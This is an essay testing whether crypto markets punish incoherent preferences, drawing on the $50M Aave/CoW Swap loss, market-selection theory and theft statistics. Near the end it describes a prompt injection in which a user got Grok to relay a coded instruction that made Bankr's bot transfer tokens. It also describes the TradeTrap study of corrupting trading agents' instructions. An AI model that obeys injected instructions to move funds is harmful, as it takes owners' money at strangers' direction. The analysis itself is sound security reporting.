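Aave's team emphasized that the website had warned the trader of a 99.9 percent price impact and that, according to its records, the trader had ticked a required box accepting that the whole value might be lost. According to yyctrader's *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, the team said the main cause was routing a large trade through an illiquid market.

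CoW Swap's team described several failures of its own system. Three solvers offered quotes, the best of which would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million. The software that checks quotes rejected all three because of an outdated limit on gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures the computing work in a transaction. Only the quote for 329 AAVE passed. A solver with a better route later won two auctions for the order but submitted neither transaction and stopped bidding, which left the order to a solver with a worse route. The team also suspected that the transaction had leaked, because the winning solver sent it through a private channel but Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum's ledger, gave it a label reserved for transactions seen in the public queue.

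Even the best quotes implied a loss of about 90 percent. The size of the order, relative to the pools solvers could use at once, therefore accounts for roughly $45 million of the loss, and the software failures for at most $5 million to $6 million. The outdated limit may have cost the trader nothing. Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* reports that the best route needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction, so it would have failed anyway. The suspected leak probably affected who collected the money more than how much the trader lost.

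After the swap, the small pool held almost 18,000 ETH and a third of one AAVE, so anyone who sold it a modest amount of AAVE could take out most of the ETH. By the pool's pricing formula, about 130 AAVE, worth roughly $15,000, was enough to withdraw the 17,929 ETH that one bot took. According to Rekt, the bot paid 13,087 ETH, worth about $27 million at the previous day's price, to Titan, the block's builder, for the place right after the swap. The bot kept 4,824 ETH, or about $10 million. Counting other trades in the same block, DL News estimates that Titan received about $35 million and the bots about $13 million. Aave collected a fee of $110,368, which it offered to return, and the solver that filled the order earned about $340.

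Sources disagree about whether this was a sandwich attack. ForkLog's *Investor Loses $50 Million in Token Swap on Aave* calls it a classic one, in which the bot borrowed ETH and bought AAVE on the exchange Bancor to push up the price before the trader's order went through. The Block also mentions reports of a sandwich attack, but notes that CoW Swap's team described only backruns, which are trades placed right after someone else's. Rekt argues there was no sandwich attack because nobody had used the SushiSwap pool before the trader's order reached it.

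The arithmetic supports Rekt's account, because the trader's AAVE and the solver's surplus together come to almost exactly what the untouched pool would have paid. Buying AAVE on Bancor would not have changed the price in that pool, and the bot may have bought it only to have some to sell to the pool afterwards.

### What the test implies for the swap

Once the trader had signed the order, preferences no longer affected the outcome. An expected-utility maximizer who had signed the same order would have received the same 327 AAVE. The test is harder to apply to the moment before, when the trader ticked the box. A replacement that wanted to keep its money and understood that it was about to lose nearly all of it would have refused.

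Nobody knows whether the trader understood the warning. CoW Swap's team acknowledged that a person can click through a warning without grasping what a 99 percent price impact means in dollars, especially in a hurry or on a phone. If that happened here, the trader in practice lacked information that was on the screen. A replacement that had overlooked the same information would have ticked the box too.

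The trader may also have been misled. Ehsan, a blockchain researcher, argues that the website showed an optimistic quote but sent CoW Swap a materially different order, according to a summary in The MEV Letter, a weekly digest of blockchain trading research. He said that "the user owns none of this failure". His account is hard to reconcile with Aave's records of the warning. In an online poll with 657 votes, 44 percent blamed the website, 41 percent the trader and 15 percent the underlying programs.

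Even if the trader understood the warning perfectly, a single purchase cannot reveal a circular preference. It shows at most that the trader ranked one option above another at that moment, and a circular preference requires at least three rankings. An observer would need to know the trader's other preferences to show that this choice conflicted with them.

Aave responded by adding Aave Shield, a feature that blocks any swap with a price impact above 25 percent unless the user has turned the protection off. Marc Zeller, the founder of a group that helped to run Aave, said an earlier version of the website had a similar limit of about 30 percent. LlamaSwap, a free trading tool, blocked the same order when its founder tried to place it after the incident. These limits protect users with circular preferences and users with consistent ones equally well.

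### Careless settings as a form of incoherence

A critic might reject the distinction between preferences and settings. A buyer who leaves her slippage tolerance at 5 percent when 1 percent would do has chosen a plan that is worse by her own standards. The trader of 12 March could have bought 327 AAVE for about $36,000 and kept the rest of the $50.4 million. Arbital's introduction criticizes the owner of the coin-flip bet on the same grounds. If incoherence means following a plan when a plainly better one is available, the buyer and the trader were both incoherent.

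Whether a setting is worse by the buyer's own standards depends on her beliefs and on how urgently she needs the trade. If an attacker always takes the full tolerance, an attack costs her ETH worth about 4,762 USDC at a tolerance of 5 percent and about 952 at 1 percent, a difference of 3,810. If she uses a private channel and puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent, the looser setting costs her about 38 USDC more on average. If it also makes ordinary price movements five percentage points less likely to cancel her order, it is the better choice when a cancellation would cost her more than about 760 USDC. If she used the public queue and was certain of an attack, a cancellation would have to cost her more than about 76,000 USDC for the looser setting to be better.

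The critic has a point about settings that are careless on any reasonable assumptions. The test gives the replacement the same settings as the victim, so it cannot show whether a coherent agent would have chosen them. A stricter version would compare the victim's settings with those an expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs would have chosen. Some losses that pass the original test would fail this one.

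The broad definition counts nearly every avoidable mistake as incoherence, even failing to work out whether some huge number is prime, which makes it easy to say that markets punish incoherence. But the original claim was that losses would reshape an agent's preferences until they fitted one fixed scale of value. A buyer who lowers her slippage tolerance from 5 percent to 1 percent has stopped losing money to sandwich attacks, but if she ranked three fruits in a circle before, she still does. The two problems have different remedies, so even someone who calls both "incoherence" has to distinguish them.

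Incoherent preferences are hardest to distinguish from narrow incompetence in a trading program, because its rules for accepting trades are both its settings and the nearest thing it has to preferences. A setting such as the slippage tolerance limits how the program carries out a trade it has already selected. Rules for giving up one asset for another amount to a ranking, and they can be circular. In the test, the replacement should keep the slippage tolerance but not the circular rules.

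### Reading preferences from trades

Another objection applies even to the fruit trades, which seemed a clear case of circular preferences. Bales points out that an observer can always describe the agent as an expected-utility maximizer whose values change with time. Perhaps it values a banana above an apple at noon, a carrot above a banana at one o'clock, and an apple above a carrot at two. Each trade then gives it something it values more at the time, and its preferences at any one time need not be circular. An observer can even assign positive utility to each action the agent took and zero to everything else, in which case any behavior maximizes expected utility.

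A taste for excitement has the same effect. A gambler who loses at roulette every weekend may be paying for the thrill, as others pay for the cinema, and someone who trades tokens in a circle may enjoy trading. Observers also disagreed about the motive for the March swap, which would have left the same record on the ledger if the trader had meant to lose the money. Stocktwits' *A $50 Million Crypto Trade On Aave Went Horribly Wrong* (2026) reports that many people on social media wondered whether something nefarious was behind it.

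If any series of trades fits some set of consistent preferences, no record of trades can prove that a trader was incoherent. The test can still show that a loss is no evidence of incoherence, as it does for the sandwich attack. The objection is just as much a problem for the view that markets eliminate incoherent preferences, because if every possible trader counts as an expected-utility maximizer, there are no incoherent preferences to eliminate.

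Bales's remedy is to let an observer attribute to an agent only preferences that are plausible for other reasons. An observer can also test some explanations by their predictions. Someone who trades for excitement should switch to any cheaper source of the same excitement that is available. Someone whose values really change by the hour should refuse the banana if the offer comes at two o'clock. An explanation that needs a new taste for every trade can't be tested this way, because it predicts nothing about the next trade.

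Trading programs are easier to judge than people because their owners can say what the programs are for, and anyone with the code can see when they will trade. If the owner built a program only to make money, and its rules lead it through three trades that return it to its starting position with less money, a love of excitement won't explain the loss.

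## The view that markets select for growth of wealth

On a third view, crypto markets move wealth toward the traders whose wealth grows fastest, and consistency and competence help a trader only as far as they increase that growth. Agents with perfectly consistent preferences can have very different attitudes to risk, and so stake very different shares of their money on the same bet. Over many bets, those differences can make some agents rich and leave others broke. Such a market could enrich an agent with circular preferences and ruin an expected-utility maximizer.

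### A favorable bet that ruins a consistent agent

Suppose a trader can bet on heads at even odds, as often as she likes, with a coin she knows lands heads 60 percent of the time. She values each extra dollar equally, however many she already has. Each dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average, so she stakes everything. She does the same when she takes future bets into account, because with k bets left, every dollar she holds is worth 1.2^k dollars to her on average, and she still wants as many as possible. Her chance of having any money after n bets is 0.6^n, which is 0.6 percent after ten bets and about one in 27,000 after twenty.

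A second trader stakes 20 percent of his money each time, so a win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The average logarithm of these factors measures how fast his wealth grows in the long run. For a stake of f, it is

g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f)

With f = 0.2, this comes to about 0.0201, or 2 percent a bet. No other fixed fraction does better, because g peaks where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Choosing the stake that maximizes long-run growth is known as the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. For someone who starts with $1,000 and makes 100 bets, the results are:

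| Stake | Growth per bet | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5% | $4,500 | $7,200 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7,490 | $50,500 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $783 | $2.2 million |
| 50% | −3.4% | $33 | $13.8 million |
| 100% | ruin at the first loss | $0 | $82.8 billion |

The first trader does best on average, but only because she has a tiny chance of winning 100 times in a row. She made no mistake by her own standards, since she prefers that tiny chance of an enormous fortune. She also didn't lack information, speed or security. A replacement with the same aims would have staked everything too, so her ruin is not evidence that her preferences were incoherent.

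The second trader need not be an expected-utility maximizer. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would choose the same stakes, but he might follow the 20 percent rule out of habit and have circular preferences among apples, bananas and carrots. Even if somebody exploited those preferences after every bet, his wealth would keep growing as long as he lost less than about 2 percent of it to each exploitation.

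Something similar can happen to firms. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the theory, describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends is almost certain to fail eventually, while firms that follow some other policies have a chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the surviving old firms will be ones that did not maximize profits, contrary to Friedman's argument.

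### When traders set each other's odds

The coin bets have fixed odds, whereas a market's prices depend on what traders will pay. Suppose traders can buy tickets in each round that pay $1 if the same coin lands heads and tickets that pay $1 if it lands tails. Two traders start with equal wealth and save the same share of it each round. One spends 60 percent of her savings on heads tickets and 40 percent on tails tickets, and the other divides his equally.

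The price of a heads ticket is then the average of 60 and 50 cents, weighted by the traders' wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. Each head multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These are the same factors as for the gambler who stakes 20 percent, so the first trader's lead also grows by about 2 percent a round. If 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, she will have 88 percent of the wealth and a heads ticket will cost almost 59 cents. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician's confidence in two competing hypotheses would.

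In 1992, Blume and Easley analyzed markets of this kind in which traders may follow any rule for saving and betting, even one that makes no sense as a way of pursuing a goal. If one trader's rule makes her share of total wealth grow faster on average than anyone else's, she eventually owns everything. She can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings among the tickets in proportion to the true probabilities. Some expected-utility maximizers follow rules that make their wealth grow more slowly, and traders whose rules fit no rational preferences can drive them out.

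### Accuracy and patience

Later work let the traders choose how much to save, and the results came out more favorable to well-informed agents. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, considered expected-utility maximizers who live forever and consume part of their wealth in every period. The markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on anything they disagree about. When the coin is tossed each period, a trader's fate depends on a survival index:

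s = ln β − [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the true probability of heads, q is the probability the trader assigns to it, and β is her discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. The bracket is zero if her belief is correct and grows as q moves away from p. For the trader who thinks the coin is fair, it is 0.0201, the same 2 percent as before. A trader's consumption eventually falls toward zero if anyone else in the market has a higher index.

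A trader's patience can make up for his errors in belief. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of about −0.041, while a trader who wrongly thinks the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.99 has an index of about −0.030. Because his index is higher, the second trader will end up with nearly all the wealth, and the price of a heads ticket will settle at his mistaken estimate of 50 cents.

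The index doesn't contain the trader's attitude to risk. To see why, suppose that traders 1 and 2 buy and sell tickets until neither wants to trade any further. The ratio of their marginal utilities (how much each would value a little more consumption) then satisfies

u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = κ · (β₁/β₂)^t · (P₁/P₂)

where t is the number of periods so far, κ is a constant, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two traders assigned in advance to the sequence of tosses that actually occurred. If they are equally patient but trader 1 is more accurate, the right-hand side grows without limit. Total consumption is limited, so trader 1's marginal utility can't fall to zero. Trader 2's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if his consumption shrinks to nothing. The exact shapes of their utility functions affect how quickly this happens, but not who disappears.

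These theorems don't cover the trader who staked everything on the coin, because they assume that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A trader who fits that assumption never accepts having nothing in an outcome she thinks possible, but for someone who values money linearly, the last dollar is worth no more than any other. The coin game also differs from the theorems because a bookmaker offers the same odds however large the stakes become and pays winners with money from outside the game. In the theorems, total consumption has a fixed upper limit, and prices move against anyone who bets heavily. With the coin's fixed odds, an agent whose utility is wealth to the power 0.6 would stake about 47 percent on each toss, and its wealth would shrink by about 2 percent a bet, even though it meets the condition on marginal utility.

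Every trader in these theorems is coherent, so the theorems show which coherent traders lose, not that markets remove incoherent ones. Blume and Easley stress that the axioms put almost no limit on what a trader may believe. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss, whatever the earlier results, is as coherent as someone who gives the correct probability. Even a coherent trader who learns the truth can eventually lose nearly all his wealth to an equally patient trader who has fewer unknown quantities to estimate and so learns faster.

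### When traders cannot bet against a mistake

If some bets are unavailable, an accurate trader can lose to an inaccurate one. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders save by buying the same asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one trader believes that it triples it. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth ten periods later. She knows that he is wrong but can't bet against his belief. With a complete set of markets, an optimist like this would disappear instead.

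Coury and Sciubba showed in 2012 that in incomplete markets generally, some traders survive with beliefs that never converge on the truth, whatever their discount factors. Many small crypto tokens have no futures market and few lenders, so a skeptic can refuse to buy but cannot easily bet on a fall. Optimists may therefore keep their influence over these tokens longer than over ETH.

### Mistakes that help

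A mistaken belief can also make an overcautious trader richer by leading her to take more risk. Suppose a trader with a relative risk aversion of 4 bets on the 60 percent coin. She is much more cautious than the Kelly rule. If she knows the true odds, she will stake about 5 percent of her wealth, which will grow by 0.9 percent a bet. If she wrongly believes the probability of heads is 0.7, she will stake about 10.6 percent, and her wealth will grow by 1.6 percent a bet. But if she believes the probability is 0.97, she will stake 41 percent and slowly lose her money.

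De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, argued that noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary could come to own most of a market. These traders take too much risk, but they earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion. However, De Long and colleagues assumed that noise traders don't affect prices. If noise traders owned most of the wealth, their mistakes would move prices, and rational traders might profit from that.

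Blume and Easley also reject the argument that a few lucky noise traders can keep the group rich while the typical one fails. The coin example shows why. Suppose a million people each start with $1 and stake everything on every flip of their own coin. After 20 bets, about 37 of them should still have money, but together they will have about $38 million. A million people who staked 20 percent each time would have only about $2.2 million. However, any fixed number of people who stake everything will eventually all go broke. After 40 bets, there is only about one chance in 750 that anyone in the first group has any money.

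*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) shows that an irrational trader who affects prices can outlast a rational one. In its model, two traders with the same risk aversion, γ, each start with half of a company's stock and consume nothing until a final date. One overestimates the growth of the company's dividends by η times their variance. If η is between 0 and 2(γ − 1), this trader survives in the long run and the rational one does not. With a risk aversion of 5 and dividends that vary by 18 percent a year, the trader could overestimate annual growth by up to about 26 percentage points and still survive. Pessimists and more extreme optimists do not survive.

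Total dividends in this model can grow or shrink without limit, whereas the theorems assume that total consumption stays within fixed bounds. Kogan and colleagues say that irrational traders could still survive if everyone consumed over time, as long as the model put no further restrictions on preferences or total income. They also show that a trader with almost no wealth can affect prices. In one example, a trader with negligible wealth halves the price of a stock relative to a bond by spending most of his money on claims that pay out when dividends are very low. Other traders value extra money so much in those cases that a small purchase makes a large difference. The wealth that irrational traders have left may therefore understate their effect on prices.

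Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found that investors with wrong beliefs eventually disappear if everyone has the same preferences, but that this process is "excessively slow" at realistic settings. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can dominate.

For the two traders buying heads and tails tickets, the time selection takes depends on the size of the error. If the true probability of heads is 0.6 and one trader knows this while the other thinks it is 0.55, the second trader's share of their wealth will typically fall from half to 1 percent in about 900 rounds, or two and a half years at one bet a day. If he thinks it is 0.59, the same fall will take about 22,000 rounds, or 60 years. Crypto markets can speed up selection where bets are settled often, as with bots that trade in every block, but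 they speed it up less for beliefs about which blockchain will be popular in ten years.

### Traders who do not maximize expected utility

The traders in the Sandroni and Blume–Easley theorems all maximize expected utility, and one number usually determines both how much a trader dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Economists often use recursive preferences instead, which separate the two. Unlike an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, an agent with recursive preferences may care how early it learns the outcome of a gamble, even if it can't act on the news.

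*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies two traders who have identical recursive preferences but disagree about economic growth. The less accurate trader can survive alongside the more accurate one, or even take over. In a 2013 draft, Borovička explains that a trader who is running out of money can "outsave" her extinction. Prices then mostly reflect the other trader's beliefs, so they look wrong to her and she expects high returns from betting against them. If she responds by saving more, the extra saving can make up for her bad bets.

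*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture from the economics teaching project QuantEcon, gives the formulas. Both traders can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone consumption when returns rise. Suppose risk aversion is 10, the elasticity is 1.5 and the economy's growth varies by 2 percent a year. By these formulas, a trader who overestimates annual growth by 0.2 percentage points will drive out one who estimates it correctly. If she overestimates it by a full percentage point, both will survive. With ordinary preferences and the same risk aversion, the elasticity would have to be 0.1, and the accurate trader would win in both cases.

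Borovička's result weakens the claim that markets select for accurate beliefs, but both of his traders have the same preferences, so it doesn't compare traders who maximize expected utility with traders who don't. Scott Condie made that comparison in a 2008 paper that Blume and Easley summarize. Some of his traders are averse to ambiguity. They consider a range of probabilities for each event, rather than a single one, and choose the portfolio whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest.

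In complete markets where the economy's total income is certain, these traders can survive alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs, but they don't affect prices in the long run. If total income is risky and the true probabilities lie well inside their range, they disappear. Either they avoid the risk, and the other traders earn the reward for bearing it, or they take some and bet as if the worst probabilities in the range were correct. In the second case, they lose for the same reason as an expected-utility maximizer with false beliefs.

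Neither model has a trader with circular preferences. On the growth view, such a trader's fate would depend on how much money others actually took from it and how fast it could replace that money. Losses from theft or a badly executed trade would reduce its growth in the same way.

### What crypto capital has rewarded

The claim that wealth goes to traders whose wealth grows fastest is nearly a tautology unless a lasting trait, such as patience or the size of a trader's stakes, determines growth. Evidence from crypto projects that advertise AI trading agents suggests that money can flow for reasons that have little to do with how well an agent trades. In many of these projects, the public can buy a token linked to the agent, while the agent's funds sit in a separate treasury.

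Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, studied 11 such treasuries on Solana and 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens. They counted both completed sales and changes in the value of what each wallet still held. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had gained $34.3 million, mostly in unrealized gains, and the token holders had lost $191.7 million overall. Yu, Zhao and Sui's affiliations include Pantera Capital, a crypto investor, and Ava Labs, a blockchain developer, which both have a financial interest in the industry.

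Results differed widely between projects. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money, but its token holders gained $24.1 million. The average holder at Aiccelerate DAO lost $16,614, even though the treasury made money. Across the project's 9,982 wallets, that is about $166 million, which is most of the overall loss for all projects. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million.

A token's price also had little to do with the money its agent managed. Axelrod's tokens were worth $22.7 million in total at their peak, but its treasury never held more than $2,244. In a related sample of ten agents, nearly all the treasuries peaked after the token's price did. Investors therefore bid up the tokens before the agents had built up large funds.

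Of all wallets, 62 percent lost money. The top 1 percent of the 259,016 profitable wallets took 81.4 percent of the gains, or $1.81 billion. Yu and colleagues say this is mainly because a few people bought early and most of the rest bought near the top. Agent tokens fell by an average of 93 percent from their peaks, while SOL, Solana's own currency, fell by at most 54 percent. The survival theorems concern traits that affect every bet, rather than a single lucky purchase that makes someone rich early in a boom.

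The figures for individual wallets are rough, because the method treats any tokens that arrive in a wallet as bought at that day's price. A founder who received tokens for free would appear to have paid for them, which understates the founder's gain. The tokens also rose and fell together in a single boom, so the sample is closer to one long bet than to hundreds of independent ones.

Selling tokens can also bring an agent money it hasn't earned by trading. In the theorems, a trader who bets badly can rely only on a fixed stream of income, but a popular agent can raise new funds after a loss. Friedman allowed for this when he wrote that outside money could keep an unprofitable business going. Conversely, an agent with consistent preferences and a good strategy might never attract enough money to matter.

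Even a treasury's profits may not reflect an agent's decisions. Only three of the ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined in a wider survey actively traded pooled money. The ledger records what a wallet bought and sold, but not whether software or a person chose the trades.

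## What the records of crypto losses show

The fullest public records of crypto losses come from companies that trace stolen funds or check software for flaws. These companies report losses of billions of dollars a year. By the replacement test, almost none of these losses are evidence of incoherent preferences, because an expected-utility maximizer with the same keys, software and information would have lost as much. But the companies count thefts, so their figures would not include a trader who lost her savings by swapping tokens in a circle.

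### Thefts in 2025

Thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to a count by the tracing company Chainalysis reported in The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) gives $3.41 billion up to early December, slightly more than its figure of $3.38 billion for 2024.

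Fortune (2025) reports that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen in 2025. The largest was in February, when thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, or $1.5 billion according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. The FBI held North Korea responsible for that hack, and Chainalysis attributes about 60 percent of the funds stolen that year to North Korean hackers.

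Some of these hackers relied on insiders with privileged access. Others sent emails and text messages with links that let them into the wallet of anyone who clicked. Fortune puts the number of break-ins to personal wallets at 158,000. People who click such a link do so because they are wrong about where it leads, not because their preferences are incoherent.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft on record. *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) reports that leading analysts attributed the theft to an elite North Korean hacking unit. The money was in a hot wallet, whose keys stay on internet-connected computers so the exchange can pay withdrawals quickly.

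The stolen assets included about 18,270 bitcoin worth $1.42 billion, 519,000 ETH worth $1.17 billion, and 233 million XRP worth $292 million, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic cited in 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). The hackers also took stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value. According to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026), a quick freeze on more than $3 billion of the stablecoins limited the damage.

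The hackers may have stolen a key, corrupted a supplier's software or deceived an employee. In each case Binance would have lost the money even if all its staff had been expected-utility maximizers.

Binance's customers may have lost nothing. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the exchange had already replaced 90 percent of the stolen assets and would cover the rest from company funds. InternetUA reports that Bitget lost $387.5 million in the year's second-largest theft and reimbursed its customers from a protection fund. In the third-largest, hackers used a software error to take 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid Network, and returned $285 million after negotiations. Crypto losses are therefore less final than the usual description of these markets suggests, at least for customers of large firms. Customers who get refunds also have little reason to change their behavior,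 let alone their preferences.

### Why the totals differ

PeckShield, which like CertiK sells security services, counted 56 major hacks in October 2026, with losses of $6.48 billion. *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives another tally of 45 incidents and $6.469 billion. CertiK estimated losses of about $6.5 billion, but 品傳媒 reports that $3.03 billion of that had been recovered or frozen, which leaves a net loss of $3.47 billion, just over half the headline figure.

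Tallies of crypto losses for the third quarter differ more in the number of incidents than in the amount lost. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports one tally of $1.28 billion over 268 incidents and another of $1.18 billion over 107. The amounts are close because a few large cases account for most of the money. The incident counts probably differ because firms disagree about how small a case is worth counting.

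Trends are even less reliable. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) compares $8.74 billion in 2026 with $2.51 billion in 2025. Chainalysis counted almost $1 billion more for 2025. Without Binance, the 2026 figure would be about $2.44 billion, slightly below Francis's figure for 2025. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) gives 64 major hacks in November, eight more than in October, but losses of only $268.8 million, about half of them at the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa.

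The firms that compile these counts sell protection against theft, so they gain from large totals and have little reason to look for losses that their products could not have prevented. That bias matters little for the Binance theft, which several firms put at about the same size, but it matters more for using the totals to judge what crypto markets punish in general.

### What the thieves exploited

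Hacken, a company that audits blockchain software, attributed about 77 percent of losses in the third quarter of 2026 to compromised suppliers, tools and infrastructure. CertiK attributed $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses it counted in November to 11 wallet breaches. These categories overlap, since a thief may compromise a supplier to break into a wallet.

The security firm SlowMist's public database listed 2,328 "hack events" and about $39.1 billion in losses by late October 2026. In one case, thieves took nearly $400,000 from 29 users of the prediction market Predict.fun, signing each transfer with the owner's key. SlowMist classes the theft as a key leak, but Predict.fun's team traced it to another company's compromised documentation website, so another security firm could have classed it as a supplier breach.

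A smart contract's rules, like a trading program's, can work as preferences, so flaws in smart contracts need a closer look. In another of SlowMist's cases, a lending pool on the Avalanche blockchain treated a scheduled repayment as already received, so a borrower could draw about $1.01 million a second time. Each step followed the contract's rules, and the contract ended up poorer, much like the agent with the apple. But the contract's record of what it had received was false. A lender with consistent preferences and the same false record would also have lent the money again.

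A contract with a different flaw could fail the test. If it sold a token for $1.00 and bought it back for $1.10, it would lose money because of its own prices, without any false information. SlowMist's label for the lending pool, "Smart Contract Vulnerability", would also fit this contract. The database may therefore list some true money pumps under the same label as ordinary programming mistakes.

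### Losses from sandwich attacks and loose tolerances

A sandwich attack doesn't require breaking into anything, and the sums are much smaller than in hacks. If the loss of about $13 in the attack of 10 March 2026 were typical, a million victims would together lose about $13 million, less than half of what thieves took in the tenth-largest hack of the year.

Losses from badly set tolerances are harder to add up, because measuring one means comparing the trade with what would have happened under a tighter setting. Sometimes the tighter setting would have cancelled the order. Whether that would have left the trader better off depends on how much she needed the trade, which the ledger doesn't record.

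### AI agents that gave money away

In May 2026, an X user got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to give away 3 billion DRB tokens. The trading service Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok, and Bankr's bot acted on messages from Grok's X account. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user sent the wallet a digital membership card, then asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass it on to the bot. The message was an instruction to transfer the tokens, which the bot carried out.

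Estimates of the loss depend on the price of an obscure token. The AI Incident Database puts it at about $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* at about $150,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range between the two. Bankr told BeInCrypto that it had recovered 80 percent of the funds and that the other 20 percent was in dispute.

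Bankr's bot followed an order from the account that controlled the wallet. An expected-utility maximizer that couldn't tell who had really written the order would also have sent the tokens. Grok's case is harder to judge. A maximizer in its place would have refused if it wanted to keep the tokens and understood what its reply would do. But it isn't clear that Grok wanted to keep them in any sense, and Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The clearest fault was in the permissions, which let a stranger's text work as an instruction to spend money.

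In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens without being attacked. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after it and sent it 5 percent of the supply. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a user asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent meant to send about $300 worth of its tokens but sent all of them, some 53 million.

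A software crash caused the loss. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) says that a tool name longer than 200 characters caused an error, which forced him to start a new session. The agent still had its notes and its habit of tipping people, but no longer knew that it owned a large stock of tokens. It bought a few more, checked its balance, and assumed that it had just bought all the tokens there. An expected-utility maximizer with the same false belief who wanted to give away $300 would have made the same transfer.

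ForkLog values the gift at about $250,000 and SolanaFloor at about $441,000, but the recipient sold it for only about $40,000. The formula for automated pools shows how that can happen. If tokens have a quoted value of V dollars and the pool holds y dollars, then selling them all at once brings in

V · y / (V + y)

A $40,000 payout for tokens valued at $441,000 is consistent with a pool holding about $44,000. Headline losses in thinly traded tokens can therefore be ten times what anyone could have collected.

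The accident didn't ruin the agent either. The story drew many traders to the token, and the resulting fees went into the agent's wallet, which reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. If markets select for growth of wealth, this one rewarded the agent even though it had lost track of what it owned.

### Experiments on agents that trade or research markets

Incidents like these come to light because they are strange or funny, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Controlled tests are better evidence. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, built a benchmark called CAIA from questions asked by people who work with crypto. They started with more than 10,000 questions, had experts review the best, and kept 178 with answers that anyone can check. Many are about how funds moved on a blockchain or whether a project is sound.

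The 17 models tested answered 12 to 28 percent of the questions correctly from memory. With 23 tools, some of which read blockchain data directly, the best model, GPT-5, reached 67.4 percent, while junior human analysts averaged 80 percent. The tools could supply every correct answer, but 55.5 percent of the models' tool calls were searches of the web or Twitter, where misleading claims about crypto are common. No model made the single tool call that would have answered a question about how many tokens had launched on a certain site in a month.

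The human score comes from 16 people who each answered about a tenth of the questions, so the gap of about 13 points is uncertain. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Nobody attacked the models or let them trade during the test. CAIA measures whether a model can find and check information, so a low score suggests narrow incompetence.

One of its results does bear on consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tools, got 39.3 percent of the questions right on a single attempt, but 62.4 percent right at least once in five attempts. It was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others on at least 23 percent of the questions. If an owner let several copies trade from one wallet, one copy might buy a token for more than another would sell it for, and a third party could profit by buying from the second and selling to the first. Dai and colleagues did not test whether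 anyone could do this.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tampered directly with trading agents. They replayed a month of prices for about 100 US stocks, gave each agent $5,000, and corrupted one part of its system at a time. One agent chose its own tools, and the other followed fixed steps. Altering the first agent's instructions cut its return from 7.81 percent to 0.89 percent.

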